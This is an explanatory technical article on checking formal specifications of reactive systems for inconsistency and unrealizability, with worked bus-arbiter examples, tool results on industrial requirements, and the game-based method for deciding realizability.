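# Checking formal specifications for conflicts and unrealizability before deployment

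## What does it mean for a specification to be inconsistent or unrealizable?

Reactive systems are computer systems that keep interacting with their surroundings instead of computing one answer and stopping. Hardware circuits, communication protocols and the embedded controllers in aircraft, medical pumps and robots all work this way. Engineers sometimes write the requirements for such a system as formulas in a formal logic. A program can check this set of formulas, called a specification, for faults before anyone builds the system.

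A specification is inconsistent if its requirements contradict each other, so that no behavior could meet them all. It is unrealizable if no controller can meet it under every possible behavior of the environment. Every inconsistent specification is therefore unrealizable, but a consistent specification can be unrealizable too. *Realizable and Unrealizable Specifications of Reactive Systems* (Abadi, Lamport and Wolper, 1989), one of the papers that introduced the concept, traced such cases to "specifying the behavior of part of the universe outside the implementor's control". For instance, a requirement that a pilot never press two buttons at once is consistent, but no autopilot software can enforce it.

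### Traces and temporal logic

The usual formal model divides time into steps, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and describes each step by a fixed set of true-or-false variables. The environment sets some of these variables, called inputs, such as sensor readings, requests and failures, and the controller sets the others, called outputs. A state is one assignment of values to all the variables, and a trace is an infinite sequence of states. Traces are infinite because a reactive system has no scheduled end. A specification defines which traces are acceptable.

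Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about programs, is a common language for writing formal specifications. Its formulas combine variables using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "implies" (→) and "exactly when" (↔), along with operators that refer to later steps.

| Operator | Reading | True at step i if |
|---|---|---|
| ○p | next p | p is true at step i + 1 |
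| ◇p | eventually p | p is true at step i or at some later step |
| □p | always p | p is true at step i and at every later step |
| p U q | p until q | q is true at some step k, no earlier than i, and p is true at every step from i up to k − 1 |

Many papers write X, F and G for ○, ◇ and □. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. The operators can be nested, and two combinations are common. The formula □(p → ◇q) means that whenever p is true, q is true at the same step or a later one, with no limit on how much later. The formula □◇p means that p is true infinitely often, since after any step there is a later one where p is true.

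Few controllers can do their job in every environment, so a specification normally combines assumptions about what the environment will do with guarantees about what the controller must achieve. It has the form "if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold", or A → G. Lamport and Abadi (1993), in *Composing Specifications*, wrote it as "E implies M", with E for the environment. Once the environment breaks an assumption, A → G is true whatever the controller does, so the specification no longer constrains the controller.

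### A bus arbiter

An arbiter is a circuit that gives several devices turns on a shared communication line, or bus. It is a stock example in this field. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, use a version that controls access to a standard on-chip bus from the chip designer ARM. Two devices ask for the bus through the inputs r1 and r2, and the arbiter answers through the outputs g1 and g2. A further input, a, is true when the bus is available and false when some third party has locked it. The arbiter has four guarantees:

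- □(r1 → ◇g1): device 1 eventually gets a grant after each request.
- □(r2 → ◇g2): device 2 does too.
- □(¬g1 ∨ ¬g2): the arbiter never gives both grants at once.
- □(¬a → (¬g1 ∧ ¬g2)): the arbiter gives no grant while the bus is locked.

Suppose for now that there are no assumptions. The guarantees do not contradict each other, since the trace below satisfies all of them. In the trace, 1 means true, 0 means false, and the four steps repeat forever.

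| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| r2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| g1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| g2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both devices request the bus at step 0. The arbiter grants it to device 1 immediately and to device 2 at step 2, so the grants never coincide. The arbiter grants nothing at steps 1 and 3, when the bus is locked.

Yet nobody can build this arbiter. Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019), in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, show this with an input sequence in which device 1 makes a request at step 0 and the bus stays locked forever. If the arbiter gives a grant at any step, it breaks the lock rule. If it never gives a grant, the request goes unanswered, which breaks the first guarantee.

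The fourth guarantee, the lock, makes the specification unrealizable. Without it, the arbiter is easy to build. As Finkbeiner points out in the lecture notes *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, the circuit can ignore its inputs and alternate grants between the two devices.

### Two quantifier patterns

The difference between the two faults comes down to who picks the inputs. Write x for an infinite sequence of inputs, y for an infinite sequence of outputs, and φ(x, y) for the statement that the combined trace meets the specification. A controller is a rule f that looks at the inputs so far and picks the next outputs, and f(x) is the output sequence it produces when the inputs are x. Then:

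- Satisfiable: ∃x ∃y φ(x, y). Some input sequence and some output sequence together meet the specification.
- Realizable: ∃f ∀x φ(x, f(x)). Some controller meets the specification for every input sequence.

"Inconsistent" means "not satisfiable". We can show that a specification is satisfiable by choosing convenient inputs, as in the trace above, where the bus is unlocked at every second step. But to show that it is realizable, we need a controller, fixed in advance, that meets the specification whatever inputs arrive.

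A specification is satisfiable if some trace meets both its assumptions and its guarantees, A ∧ G. It is realizable if some controller makes A → G true for every input sequence. A realizable specification is therefore also satisfiable, provided the environment can meet its assumptions while the controller runs. If the assumptions contradict each other, the environment cannot meet them, and every controller realizes the specification although no trace satisfies it.

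The pattern ∀x ∃y φ(x, y) lies between these two and requires that, for every input sequence, some output sequence satisfies the specification. The arbiter fails even this condition, because no output sequence satisfies its specification when the bus is locked forever. But a specification can meet the condition and still be unrealizable. Suppose there is one input r and one output g, and the requirement is □(g ↔ ○r), so g must be true exactly when r will be true one step later. If the whole input sequence is known in advance, shifting r one step earlier gives a suitable output sequence. A controller receives inputs one at a time, so it would have to know the next input before it arrives. Pnueli (2006), in the conference talk *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, called this ability "clairvoyance". The reversed requirement, □(r ↔ ○g), is trivial to realize, because the controller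 only has to remember r for one step.

Unlike an arbitrary function, a controller can use only past inputs, and this restriction turns realizability into a game. The environment and the controller take turns setting their variables, forever. The controller wins if the resulting trace meets the specification, and otherwise the environment wins. A specification is realizable exactly when the controller has a winning strategy.

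Büchi and Landweber (1967), in *Solving Sequential Conditions by Finite State Strategies*, proved that for a large class of specifications, including everything LTL can express, either the controller or the environment has a winning strategy that needs only finite memory. So if no controller works, the environment has a single strategy that defeats all of them, called a counterstrategy. For the arbiter, it can be a fixed sequence in which the environment makes one request and keeps the bus locked. For □(g ↔ ○r), the environment has to react to the controller by reading g and setting r to the opposite value at the next step.

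Abadi and colleagues used a construction from set theory to show that, outside that class, there are specifications for which neither side has a winning strategy, though they added that all the examples they knew seemed artificial. Their analysis implies that if a specification of the kind engineers write is unrealizable, some environment defeats even a designer who knows in advance exactly how that environment will behave.

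### Who moves first

The definition of a controller left one thing open. When it picks its outputs for step t, does it already know the inputs of step t? *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (2026) gives both versions, under the names of two classic types of state machine. With x₀, x₁, x₂ … for the inputs at successive steps and yₜ for the outputs at step t:

- Mealy: yₜ = f(x₀, …, xₜ). The controller reads the current inputs, then chooses.
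- Moore: yₜ = f(x₀, …, xₜ₋₁). The controller chooses, then reads the current inputs.

A controller that works under the Moore convention also works under the Mealy one, since it can ignore the current input when choosing its output. The converse is false, and *Experimental Aspects of Synthesis* (2011) gives a very small example, □(r ↔ g). A Mealy controller can satisfy this by copying r to g, but a Moore controller must set g before it receives the current r, so it can't guarantee that the two match.

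The obvious remedy for the arbiter's failure is to assume that no lock lasts forever, meaning that the bus is unlocked infinitely often (□◇a).

The specification is realizable if the arbiter reads *a* before it chooses. The arbiter can then give no grant while the bus is locked and, whenever the bus is unlocked, give a grant to the device that did not get the last one. Since the bus is unlocked infinitely often, each device gets infinitely many grants, so every request is eventually answered.

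The same formulas are unrealizable if the arbiter must choose first at each step. The environment requests the bus for device 1 at step 0 and sets a to true, leaving the bus unlocked, as long as the arbiter gives no grant. When the arbiter gives its first grant, the environment sets a to false in that same step, so the arbiter has granted a locked bus. The environment then leaves the bus unlocked from the next step on, so its assumption still holds. If the arbiter never gives a grant, the bus is unlocked at every step, so the assumption holds and device 1 waits forever.

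It is easy to misjudge whether an assumption is strong enough, because the answer can depend on whether the system or the environment moves first. Kress-Gazit and Torfah propose □◇a to make the arbiter realizable, which is right if the arbiter reads a first. But earlier in the same paper they adopt the convention that the system moves first, which makes the assumption too weak. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) describes the same problem in an example simplified from real hardware specifications that had turned out to be unrealizable. The example has inputs for a request and a cancellation and an output for a grant. One natural assumption, that after every request there is a step without a cancellation, was too weak for a system that produces its output before it reads its input.

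There are two ways to make the specification realizable for an arbiter that has to choose first. One is to strengthen the assumption. Georgescu and colleagues start from the assumption □a, meaning that the bus is never locked. Blind alternation then works under either convention, but □a is a much stronger claim about the hardware. The other is to change the timing of the requirements. *A High-Level LTL Synthesis Format* (2016), which defines an input language for synthesis tools, gives a mechanical conversion from Mealy to Moore that puts a "next" in front of every output. The lock rule becomes □(¬a → (¬○g1 ∧ ¬○g2)), so a lock forbids grants one step later, and a Moore arbiter can obey that. The hardware engineers would have to decide whether the bus can tolerate a grant in the same step that it locks.

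Tools differ in whether the system or the environment chooses first. In the description of *SemML 2.0* (2026), a current tool that builds controllers from LTL, the environment "typically" chooses first. A user who does not know which order a tool applied can conclude little from its verdict of "realizable" or "unrealizable".

### Where the question came from

The logician Alonzo Church raised the problem at a summer institute in 1957, in his paper *Applications of recursive arithmetic to the problem of circuit synthesis*, which was published in the proceedings in 1960. He asked whether, given a required relation between an input sequence and an output sequence, there is a circuit that always produces a correct output, and whether a procedure can find it. Büchi and Landweber settled the question with the theorem about games described above, published in 1969. Michael Rabin found another solution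 at about the same time, using automata that run on infinite trees. Both solutions took specifications in a logic so expressive that translating them into automata required, in general, too much computation to be practical.

Temporal logic revived the subject in the early 1980s, but the first work on building programs from temporal formulas was a step backwards. According to Pnueli, it concluded that a specification is realizable exactly when it is satisfiable, and the resulting programs were acceptable only if the environment cooperated fully. Abadi and colleagues similarly say that this work dealt with closed systems, which have no environment.

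Pnueli and his student Roni Rosner then returned to treating the environment as an adversary. Their 1988 paper, *A framework for the synthesis of reactive modules*, showed that a program meeting φ exists exactly when the formula (∀x)(∃y)Aφ(x, y) is valid over all tree models, where A means "along every branch". The tree prevents outputs from depending on future inputs, which the quantifier order ∀x∃y would otherwise allow. Each branch represents one way the inputs can continue, and each output value belongs to a node, so all the futures that pass through a node share its output. Their better-known 1989 paper, *On the synthesis of a reactive module*, developed the method for LTL, with a worst-case running time that grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

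In the same year, Abadi, Lamport and Wolper treated realizability as a property worth checking in its own right. Lamport later recalled that several people had come up with the idea independently at around that time, and Abadi remembered borrowing the word from intuitionistic logic, which requires constructions rather than bare existence proofs. The three thought that automatic synthesis "rarely produces usable results", so they justified checking realizability by its value for verification. If a team proves properties of an abstract design without checking realizability, someone may notice during implementation that the design is impossible, and the team then has to revise it and repeat the proofs. It is worse if nobody notices, because the programmers then build something that works but differs from the design, so the proofs no longer apply to it and it may deadlock in use.

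By 2006, Pnueli listed checking realizability as one of two places where synthesis belongs in hardware development, along with automatically constructing small circuit blocks. His example was a bus arbiter with no lock. The specification required each grant signal to keep returning to the same value as its request signal, but a device that held the bus forever could starve the other device. The algorithm reported that the specification was unrealizable. It lacked a requirement that the devices release the bus after being granted it.

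## How are requirements that contradict each other detected?

The checks that take the least computation treat inputs and outputs alike, without modeling the environment as the controller's opponent. The most basic is the satisfiability check, which joins all the requirements, including assumptions, with "and" and tests whether any trace satisfies the result.

### Searching for a trace

LTL formulas describe infinite traces, so a program cannot check the traces one by one. One method translates the formula into a Büchi automaton, a state machine that reads a trace and accepts it if a run passes through a marked state infinitely often. The formula is satisfiable exactly when the start state can reach a marked state that lies on a loop. Following the path to that state and then repeating the loop forever gives a trace that meets every requirement.

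A tableau breaks the formula into requirements on the current step and the next. For □p to be true at step i, p must be true at step i and □p at step i + 1. For ◇p to be true at step i, either p is true there or ◇p is true at step i + 1, so the search splits into two branches. A branch fails if it requires both p and ¬p at the same step, or if it postpones an "eventually" requirement forever. The formula is unsatisfiable if every branch fails.

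A third method uses SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a formula without temporal operators can be true. The tool picks a length k, makes a copy of each variable for each of the k steps, and uses the solver to search for a trace of that length that satisfies the requirements and closes into a loop. If there is none, the tool tries a larger k. This finds short traces quickly, but failing to find a trace of one length does not rule out a longer one, so the tool needs a further test to prove that no trace exists.

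The number of states in the automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, but a program can generate them as it goes, so it needs only polynomial memory. Satisfiability for LTL is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory, and the known methods take exponential time in the worst case. Realizability is harder, taking doubly exponential time in the worst case.

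### Naming the requirements that clash

A specification can contain hundreds of requirements, and the result "unsatisfiable" doesn't show an engineer which of them conflict. Many tools therefore extract an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the requirements that is contradictory by itself. A core is minimal if removing any one requirement makes it satisfiable, and minimum if no other core is smaller. For example, take four requirements: □a, □¬a, □(a → b) and □¬b. All four together are a core, but this core doesn't narrow down the conflict. The set □a, □(a → b), □¬b is a minimal core, and the pair □a, □¬a is the minimum core.

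A common technique adds a new variable sᵢ, called a switch, for each requirement φᵢ and replaces φᵢ with sᵢ → φᵢ. The solver then searches for a trace with all the switches on. If a SAT solver finds a contradiction, it can report which switches it used to derive the contradiction, and those switches identify a core.

*Computing Unsatisfiable Cores for LTLf Specifications* (Roveri, Di Ciccio and colleagues, 2024) uses such switches for LTL on finite traces, a variant for processes that end, such as business workflows. Requirements that are consistent on infinite traces can conflict on finite ones. One example in the paper has the requirements ◇a, □(a → ◇b), □(b → ◇a) and □¬(a ∧ b). On an infinite trace, a and b can alternate forever. A finite trace that satisfies the first requirement has a last step at which a or b is true. The second and third requirements force both to be true at that step,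 which the fourth forbids.

The team built four tools on existing solvers and ran them on 1,377 unsatisfiable specifications, with an hour and 4 GB of memory for each. The tool that applied SAT solving directly to finite traces was the fastest on 1,261 specifications, but it found the smallest core (a set of requirements that conflict) only about half the time. A slower tool, which derives consequences from the formulas until it reaches a contradiction, did equally well on core size. The smallest cores found had a median of 4 requirements, while the specifications averaged about 98. The tool that searched for traces of increasing length, up to 50 steps, found a core for 44 specifications and could not decide 1,278. No tool found a core for 23 specifications, although the paper's conclusion puts that number at 28.

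About two thirds of the test specifications were random combinations of standard patterns, so core sizes may differ for requirements that engineers write. None of the four tools guarantees a minimal core. An engineer can get one by removing requirements one at a time and checking whether the rest still contradict each other, which takes one more satisfiability check per requirement.

### Requirements on measured signals

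Many requirements concern quantities such as speed or flow, with explicit time limits. Signal temporal logic (STL) covers these by comparing real-valued signals with constants and attaching an interval to each temporal operator. Zamponi, Lammel and colleagues (2026), in *STLSAT*, present a satisfiability checker for the version with whole-number time steps and bounded intervals. Their example is an irrigation controller with a water flow f, in liters per minute, and three requirements:

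- □[0,100] ◇[10,40] (f ≥ 50): at every time from 0 to 100, the flow reaches 50 at some point 10 to 40 time units later.
- □[0,120] (f ≥ 50 → ◇[0,10] □[0,30] (f < 5)): whenever the flow reaches 50, a pause starts within 10 time units, and the flow then stays below 5 for 30 time units.
- □[0,120] (f < 100): the flow always stays below 100.

The first two requirements contradict each other. At time 0, the first requires the flow to reach 50 at some time t between 10 and 40. The second then requires a pause to start at some time s between t and t + 10, with the flow below 5 from s to s + 30. But the first requirement also applies at time s − 10, so the flow must reach at least 50 at some point between s and s + 30. STLSat finds the contradiction in under a second and returns these two requirements as the core.

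Each node in the tool's tableau holds the current time and the formulas still to be satisfied. Moving forward one step at a time is slow when intervals run to thousands of steps, so the tool jumps over stretches where nothing can change. An earlier tool, STLTree, which two of the same researchers helped develop, handled these jumps incorrectly. In the researchers' counterexample, x must be negative at times 3, 4 and 5, and at each time from 0 to 5, x must be non-negative either then or two steps later. Since x is negative at time 3, it must be non-negative at time 5, which is impossible. STLTree jumped from time 3 to time 5, moved the obligation for time 5 to time 7, and reported that the formula was satisfiable. An engineer who gets such a result has no reason to keep looking for a conflict. The team proved the new jump rule correct and formalized the proof in the proof assistant Lean, with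 help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol.

STLSat can also run two other engines alongside the tableau. One translates the formula into first-order logic, and the other translates it into arithmetic constraints with a copy of each variable for every time step. The table gives times in seconds for some of the published requirement sets, with a 120-second limit.

| Requirement set | Requirements | Verdict | STLTree | STLSat tableau | Fastest STLSat engine |
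|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrigation | 3 | contradictory | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.03 (arithmetic) |
| Railroad | 4 | contradictory | 5.41 | 0.03 | 0.02 (arithmetic) |
| Powertrain | 9 | consistent | 2.30 | 25.03 | 0.02 (first-order) |
| Aerospace | 31 | consistent | 8.78 | over 120 | 37.58 (arithmetic) |
| Cyber-physical system | 37 | contradictory | 3.12 | over 120 | 0.02 (first-order) |

No engine is best on every benchmark, and the older tool is still the fastest on the aerospace set. Only the tableau returns unsatisfiable cores, which are subsets of the requirements that already conflict, and these may not be minimal. So for the set of 37 requirements, STLSat proves within a fraction of a second that they contradict each other but cannot identify which ones conflict. On 63 formulas from real avionics systems, the first-order engine settled 62, each within 80 seconds, while an earlier specialized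 tool settled 46. Satisfiability is still harder in theory for this version of STL than for LTL. It is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the formula.

### Requirements that never take effect

All the avionics formulas the engine settled were satisfiable, but this is weak evidence that they are sound. Most requirements have the form "if X, then Y", and any trace in which X never happens satisfies them. For example, the requirements "if the alarm sounds, the valve opens at once" and "if the alarm sounds, the valve stays closed" can both be satisfied by a trace in which the alarm never sounds.

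A vacuity check looks for requirements that cannot take effect. In the simplest version, the tool adds ◇X, where X is the condition that triggers the requirement, to the conjunction and tests satisfiability again. If no trace remains, either the other requirements never let X happen, or X would cause a contradiction. *Vacuous Real-time Requirements* (Post, Hoenicke and Podelski, 2011) gives a more general definition, in which a requirement is vacuous if the others make it equivalent to a simpler version of itself. In the paper's example, the first requirement is that an assistance function must not stay off for more than 10 seconds after someone has pressed a button for more than 5 seconds. The second is that nobody ever presses the button for more than 3 seconds. The second makes the first equivalent to "nobody presses the button for more than 5 seconds", so the part about the assistance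 function has no effect.

Researchers tested the requirements for ten software components from automotive projects at Bosch, all of which had passed a manual review. Eight components had no vacuous requirements, one check ran out of memory, and one component contained an error. In that component, requirement 71 told the car to start regeneration when the accelerator position was 0 and the driver was braking. Requirement 3 put the accelerator position "between 0 and 100", but the formal version excluded the endpoints, so the position could never be 0 and requirement 71 could never apply. The error came from misreading an ambiguous sentence, not from what the engineers wanted the car to do. The reviewers had missed it, with more than 60 requirements between the two. Once the tool had flagged requirement 71, finding and fixing the error took about half an hour.

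### Dead ends in timed requirements

Two requirements can each take effect without trouble and still collide when their timing is unlucky. Post, Hoenicke and Podelski (2011), in *rt-Inconsistency*, illustrate this with a car's infrared lamps and a diagnostic request:

1. If the request is active while the lamps are off, the lamps do not stay off for more than 10 further seconds.
2. If the request is active, the lamps are not on during the next 6 seconds.

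Suppose that the request becomes active at time 4, with the lamps off, and stays active until time 10. The first requirement allows the lamps to stay off only until time 14, while the second keeps them off until time 16. Neither requirement has been violated at time 14, but one of them must be immediately afterwards. The conflict became unavoidable shortly after time 8, because a request still active then keeps the lamps off past time 14.

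A set of requirements is real-time inconsistent, or rt-inconsistent, if some finite trace satisfies all of them so far but no infinite continuation does. Ordinary satisfiability checking doesn't detect this, because a trace with a short request, or none, satisfies the requirements. Vacuity checking doesn't detect it either, because both requirements can take effect. One repair is to drop or weaken the second requirement. Another is to require that the request last at most 3 seconds and then stay absent for at least 10. A request from time 4 to time 7 then keeps the lamps off only until time 13, which leaves a second to turn them on. If the request comes from outside the controller, these added requirements are assumptions about the environment.

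To find such dead ends, the tool turns each requirement into an automaton with clocks and runs all the automata in parallel. It uses UPPAAL, a program for verifying timed systems, to search for a reachable state from which time cannot continue. Post and colleagues applied it to six sets of 9 to 17 requirements from Bosch. All six had passed a thorough review and were satisfiable. Three were rt-inconsistent, two were not, and the sixth was too large to check in the available memory. Debugging and fixing took between half a day and a day per set. In one case the engineers deleted two requirements, changed five and added seven.

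Becker, in *Analyzing Consistency of Formal Requirements*, observes that formal definitions of consistency tend to be either too weak or too slow to check on industrial systems. The original rt-inconsistency check was too slow, taking over an hour for one set of only ten requirements. Langenfeld, Dietsch and colleagues (2019) made it practical for larger sets in *Scalable Analysis of Real-Time Requirements* by translating the requirements into a program and using software verification tools to look for dead ends. Their tool checks two timed requirements at a time, together with all the untimed ones, so it can also identify the pair responsible. However, it can miss a dead end that arises only from three timed requirements together.

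The researchers ran the tool on specifications for ten devices at Bosch, with 26 to 701 requirements each. It found 300 rt-inconsistencies, in eight of the devices, and nine vacuous requirements. The three largest specifications took about four hours each, and the others less than eight minutes. Of roughly 310 results, Bosch classified 100 as major issues, although people had reviewed the requirements several times. The remaining results had not yet been classified and concerned requirements that newer ones had already replaced, so the share of serious faults among them is unknown. Plain contradictions were rare by comparison, and the researchers mention only one inconsistent set of requirements.

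### Goal conflicts

Requirements engineers have another way to describe requirements that clash only in some circumstances. In the late 1990s, Axel van Lamsweerde and colleagues introduced the idea of goals that diverge, meaning that they are compatible in general but not under some particular condition. Renzo Degiovanni and colleagues later automated the search for such conditions in LTL. Let Dom be the known facts about the domain, G the conjunction of the goals, and G₋ᵢ the conjunction of all the goals except the i-th. As *How to Identify Boundary Conditions with Contrasty Metric?* (2021) sets out, a formula φ is a boundary condition if it meets three conditions:

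- Logical inconsistency: Dom ∧ G ∧ φ is unsatisfiable, so the goals cannot all hold when φ does.
- Minimality: Dom ∧ G₋ᵢ ∧ φ is satisfiable for every i, so dropping any one goal removes the conflict.
- Non-triviality: φ is not equivalent to ¬G, which would only mean "the goals fail".

*Structural Similarity of Boundary Conditions and an Efficient Local Search Algorithm* (2021) points out that minimality also prevents φ from being contradictory in itself.

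For example, the bus arbiter has the guarantee □(r1 → ◇g1), which requires every request from device 1 to be granted eventually, and the guarantee □(¬a → ¬g1), the part of the lock rule that forbids grants to device 1 while the bus is locked. A boundary condition for this pair is ◇(r1 ∧ □¬a), which means that at some point device 1 makes a request and the bus is locked from then on. The two guarantees cannot both hold in that case. If the first is dropped, the arbiter can withhold the grant, and if the second is dropped, it can grant the request on the locked bus. The condition is also narrower than the negation of their conjunction, which includes, for example, a grant during a short lock.

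*Identifying Boundary Conditions with the Syntax and Semantic Information of Goals* (2022) proves that no boundary condition exists if one goal follows from the others and the domain facts, because dropping that goal never removes the conflict. A single redundant goal therefore prevents this definition from identifying any conflict in the set. An engineer can look for redundant goals beforehand with a satisfiability check, since a goal is redundant if its negation contradicts the other goals and the domain facts.

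The same paper shows that non-triviality excludes very little, since ¬(Dom ∧ G) can pass all three tests despite being even less informative than ¬G. Harmless goals can also have boundary conditions. For example, if a and b are outputs and the goals are □a and □b, then "a or b is false at step 0" is a boundary condition, even though a controller can keep both outputs true. A boundary condition is therefore not necessarily a fault. Someone has to judge whether it could really occur before deciding whether to change the goals. Repair tools can partly automate this work.

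### How these checks compare with realizability

Suppose the requirements are □(u → ○w) and □(v → ○¬w), where w is an output. If u and v are ever true at the same step, w must be both true and false at the next one, so the pair is rt-inconsistent. If u and v are inputs, the environment can make both true at once, so the specification is unrealizable, but if they are outputs, the controller can meet both requirements by never making u and v true at the same step. The rt-inconsistency check flags the pair in both cases because it does not distinguish inputs from outputs.

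The table compares the checks on this pair and some other small specifications. The variable r is an input and g is an output.

| Specification | Satisfiable | Every "if" part can occur | Every unbroken finite trace can continue | Realizable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □(r → g) ∧ □(r → ¬g) | yes | no | yes | no |
| □(u → ○w) ∧ □(v → ○¬w), with u and v as inputs | yes | yes | no | no |
| The same formulas, with u and v as outputs | yes | yes | no | yes |
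| The bus arbiter without assumptions | yes | yes | yes | no |
| □(g ↔ ○r) | yes | yes | yes | no |

The arbiter passes the first three checks because any finite trace can continue with the bus unlocked. Its boundary condition, ◇(r1 ∧ □¬a), does reveal the fault because it mentions only inputs, so the environment can make it true. In general, if the domain facts and a boundary condition both mention only inputs, some input sequence makes the goals impossible whatever the outputs are, and the specification is unrealizable.

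Even that does not detect the fault in □(g ↔ ○r), which only a clairvoyant controller could meet. Since every complete input sequence has a matching output sequence, no satisfiable condition on the inputs alone can contradict the requirement. Every finite trace that has matched so far can also be continued forever by setting r at each step to the previous value of g. But the environment controls r and can choose the opposite value. Finding this fault requires a check that accounts for who sets each variable and in what order.

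## How does a tool decide whether any controller can satisfy a specification?

A tool decides realizability by working out whether the controller or the environment can force a win in the game between them. Traces are infinite, but n true-or-false variables have only 2ⁿ combinations of values, so the game has finitely many states. The tool can sort these states by which player can force a win from each. Requirements on unbounded numbers need other methods because they allow infinitely many states.

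### Computing the winning region

The computation is simplest when each requirement restricts only the current step and the next, as "no grant while the bus is locked" does. The controller then wins if it can keep making legal moves for as long as the environment does.

For a set R of states, let Pre(R) be the set of states from which the controller can force the next state into R. Let x be the next inputs and y the next outputs. If the controller reads x before choosing y, a state s is in Pre(R) when, for every x that the assumptions allow after s, the controller can choose a y that the guarantees allow and that puts the next state, (x, y), in R. If the controller must choose y before reading x, a single y must work for every such x.

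The tool then proceeds as follows:

1. Start with Z₀, the set of all states.
2. Compute Z₁ = Pre(Z₀), Z₂ = Pre(Z₁), and so on.
3. Stop when a round removes nothing.

The set Zₖ contains the states from which the controller can survive at least k more steps, whatever the environment does. Each round can only remove states, so the process ends after at most as many rounds as there are states. The final set is called the winning region. From any state in it, the controller can always stay in the set, so it can go on forever. The specification is realizable if, for every first input that the assumptions allow, the controller has a legal first output that puts the game in the winning region.

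The winning region is the largest set Z for which Z = Pre(Z), written νZ. Pre(Z). The symbol ν stands for a greatest fixed point, which a tool finds by starting with all states and removing some. To find a least fixed point, written with μ, the tool starts with the empty set and adds states.

### A small case by hand

Suppose the bus arbiter serves a single device under a strict deadline. It has two guarantees and one assumption:

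- □(r → (g ∨ ○g)): the arbiter grants each request in the same step or the next.
- □(¬a → ¬g): the arbiter gives no grant while the bus is locked.
- □(¬a → ○a), the assumption: a lock never lasts two steps running.

The arbiter reads r and a before it chooses g. What can happen after a state depends only on whether a request is waiting (r was true and g was false) and whether the bus was locked, so there are four kinds of state. The game starts as if no request were waiting and the bus had been unlocked.

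| Request waiting | Bus | What can happen at the next step | Round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | unlocked | The arbiter grants any request, or lets it wait if the bus locks. | keep |
| no | locked | The bus has to unlock, so the arbiter can grant any request. | keep |
| yes | locked | The bus has to unlock, so the arbiter can give the overdue grant. | keep |
| yes | unlocked | The environment can lock the bus just when the grant is due. | remove |

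Round 2 checks whether the environment can force the game from any of the three remaining kinds of state into the one just removed. It cannot, because a request waits on an unlocked bus only if the arbiter withholds the grant, which it never has to do. The round therefore removes nothing, and the three kinds of state form the winning region. The starting position leads into this region, so the specification is realizable. The table also provides a controller, which issues a grant whenever the bus is unlocked and there is a new or waiting request.

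As with the arbiter that has no deadline, the same formulas are unrealizable if the arbiter has to choose its outputs before it reads the inputs, because the environment can lock the bus in the same step as the first grant.

A second version of the example adds another device with the same deadline and limits the arbiter to one grant per step. The arbiter again reads the inputs first. There are eight kinds of state, depending on which devices are waiting and whether the bus was locked. Round 1 removes four. Three have an unlocked bus and at least one device waiting, and they fail for the same reason as before. In the fourth, both devices are waiting on a locked bus. The bus then has to unlock, but two grants are due and the arbiter may give only one.

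Round 2 removes the rest:

- If nobody is waiting and the bus was unlocked, the environment can lock the bus while both devices make requests. Both are then waiting on a locked bus.
- If nobody is waiting and the bus was locked, the bus has to unlock, but both devices can make requests at that step. The arbiter grants one, and the other is left waiting on an unlocked bus.
- If one device is waiting on a locked bus, the arbiter has to serve it at the next step. The other device can make a request at that same step and is left waiting on an unlocked bus.

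The winning region is empty, so the specification is unrealizable. In the quickest defeat, both devices make requests at step 0 on a locked bus, and the arbiter must issue two grants at step 1. Assuming that the devices never make simultaneous requests during a lock would rule out this failure but would not make the specification realizable, since both can still make requests on an unlocked bus that locks one step later. An engineer who saw only the first failure might miss the second. The environment's winning moves make up a counterstrategy, which a tool can show to the engineer.

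### Full LTL

Conditions such as "eventually" need more than this, because no finite number of steps can violate them. The tool has to track which obligations the controller has not yet met, so it translates the formula into an automaton that reads the trace as the game goes on.

The Büchi automata used for satisfiability checking are not suitable for games, because they can guess. To recognize ◇□p, for instance, the automaton guesses the step from which p will stay true, and the run fails if the guess is wrong. In a satisfiability check, the tool chooses the whole trace, so it can make the trace fit the guess. In a game, the environment could wait for the guess and then make p false.

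The tool builds a deterministic automaton, which has exactly one next state for each combination of inputs and outputs. Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express some LTL formulas, such as ◇□p, so tools generally use parity automata. Each state of a parity automaton has a number, and the automaton accepts a trace if the largest number that occurs infinitely often is even.

Take the original arbiter with one device, no deadline, and the assumption that the bus is unlocked infinitely often. Treat the lock rule as a limit on the arbiter's legal moves. The guarantee □(r → ◇g) under the assumption □◇a then needs three numbers:

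- 2 if no request is unanswered,
- 1 if a request is unanswered and the bus is unlocked,
- 0 if a request is unanswered and the bus is locked.

If the arbiter keeps clearing its requests, 2 occurs infinitely often and the arbiter wins. If it leaves some request unanswered forever, 2 stops occurring. Then, if the bus keeps unlocking, 1 is the largest number that occurs infinitely often, so the arbiter loses. If the bus instead stays locked from some point on, only 0 occurs infinitely often, and the arbiter wins because the environment has broken its assumption.

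In the resulting parity game, the environment chooses inputs, the controller chooses outputs, and the automaton changes state accordingly. From every state, one player has a winning strategy that depends only on the current state. If the controller has a winning strategy from the initial state, that strategy and the automaton together form a working controller.

Building the automaton takes the most computation. A nondeterministic automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, and making it deterministic can add a second exponential, so the number of states can grow roughly like 2^(2ⁿ) for a formula of length n. At n = 5 that expression is about 4 billion, and at n = 10 it has more than 300 digits. Realizability for LTL is 2-EXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm needs doubly exponential time on some specifications.

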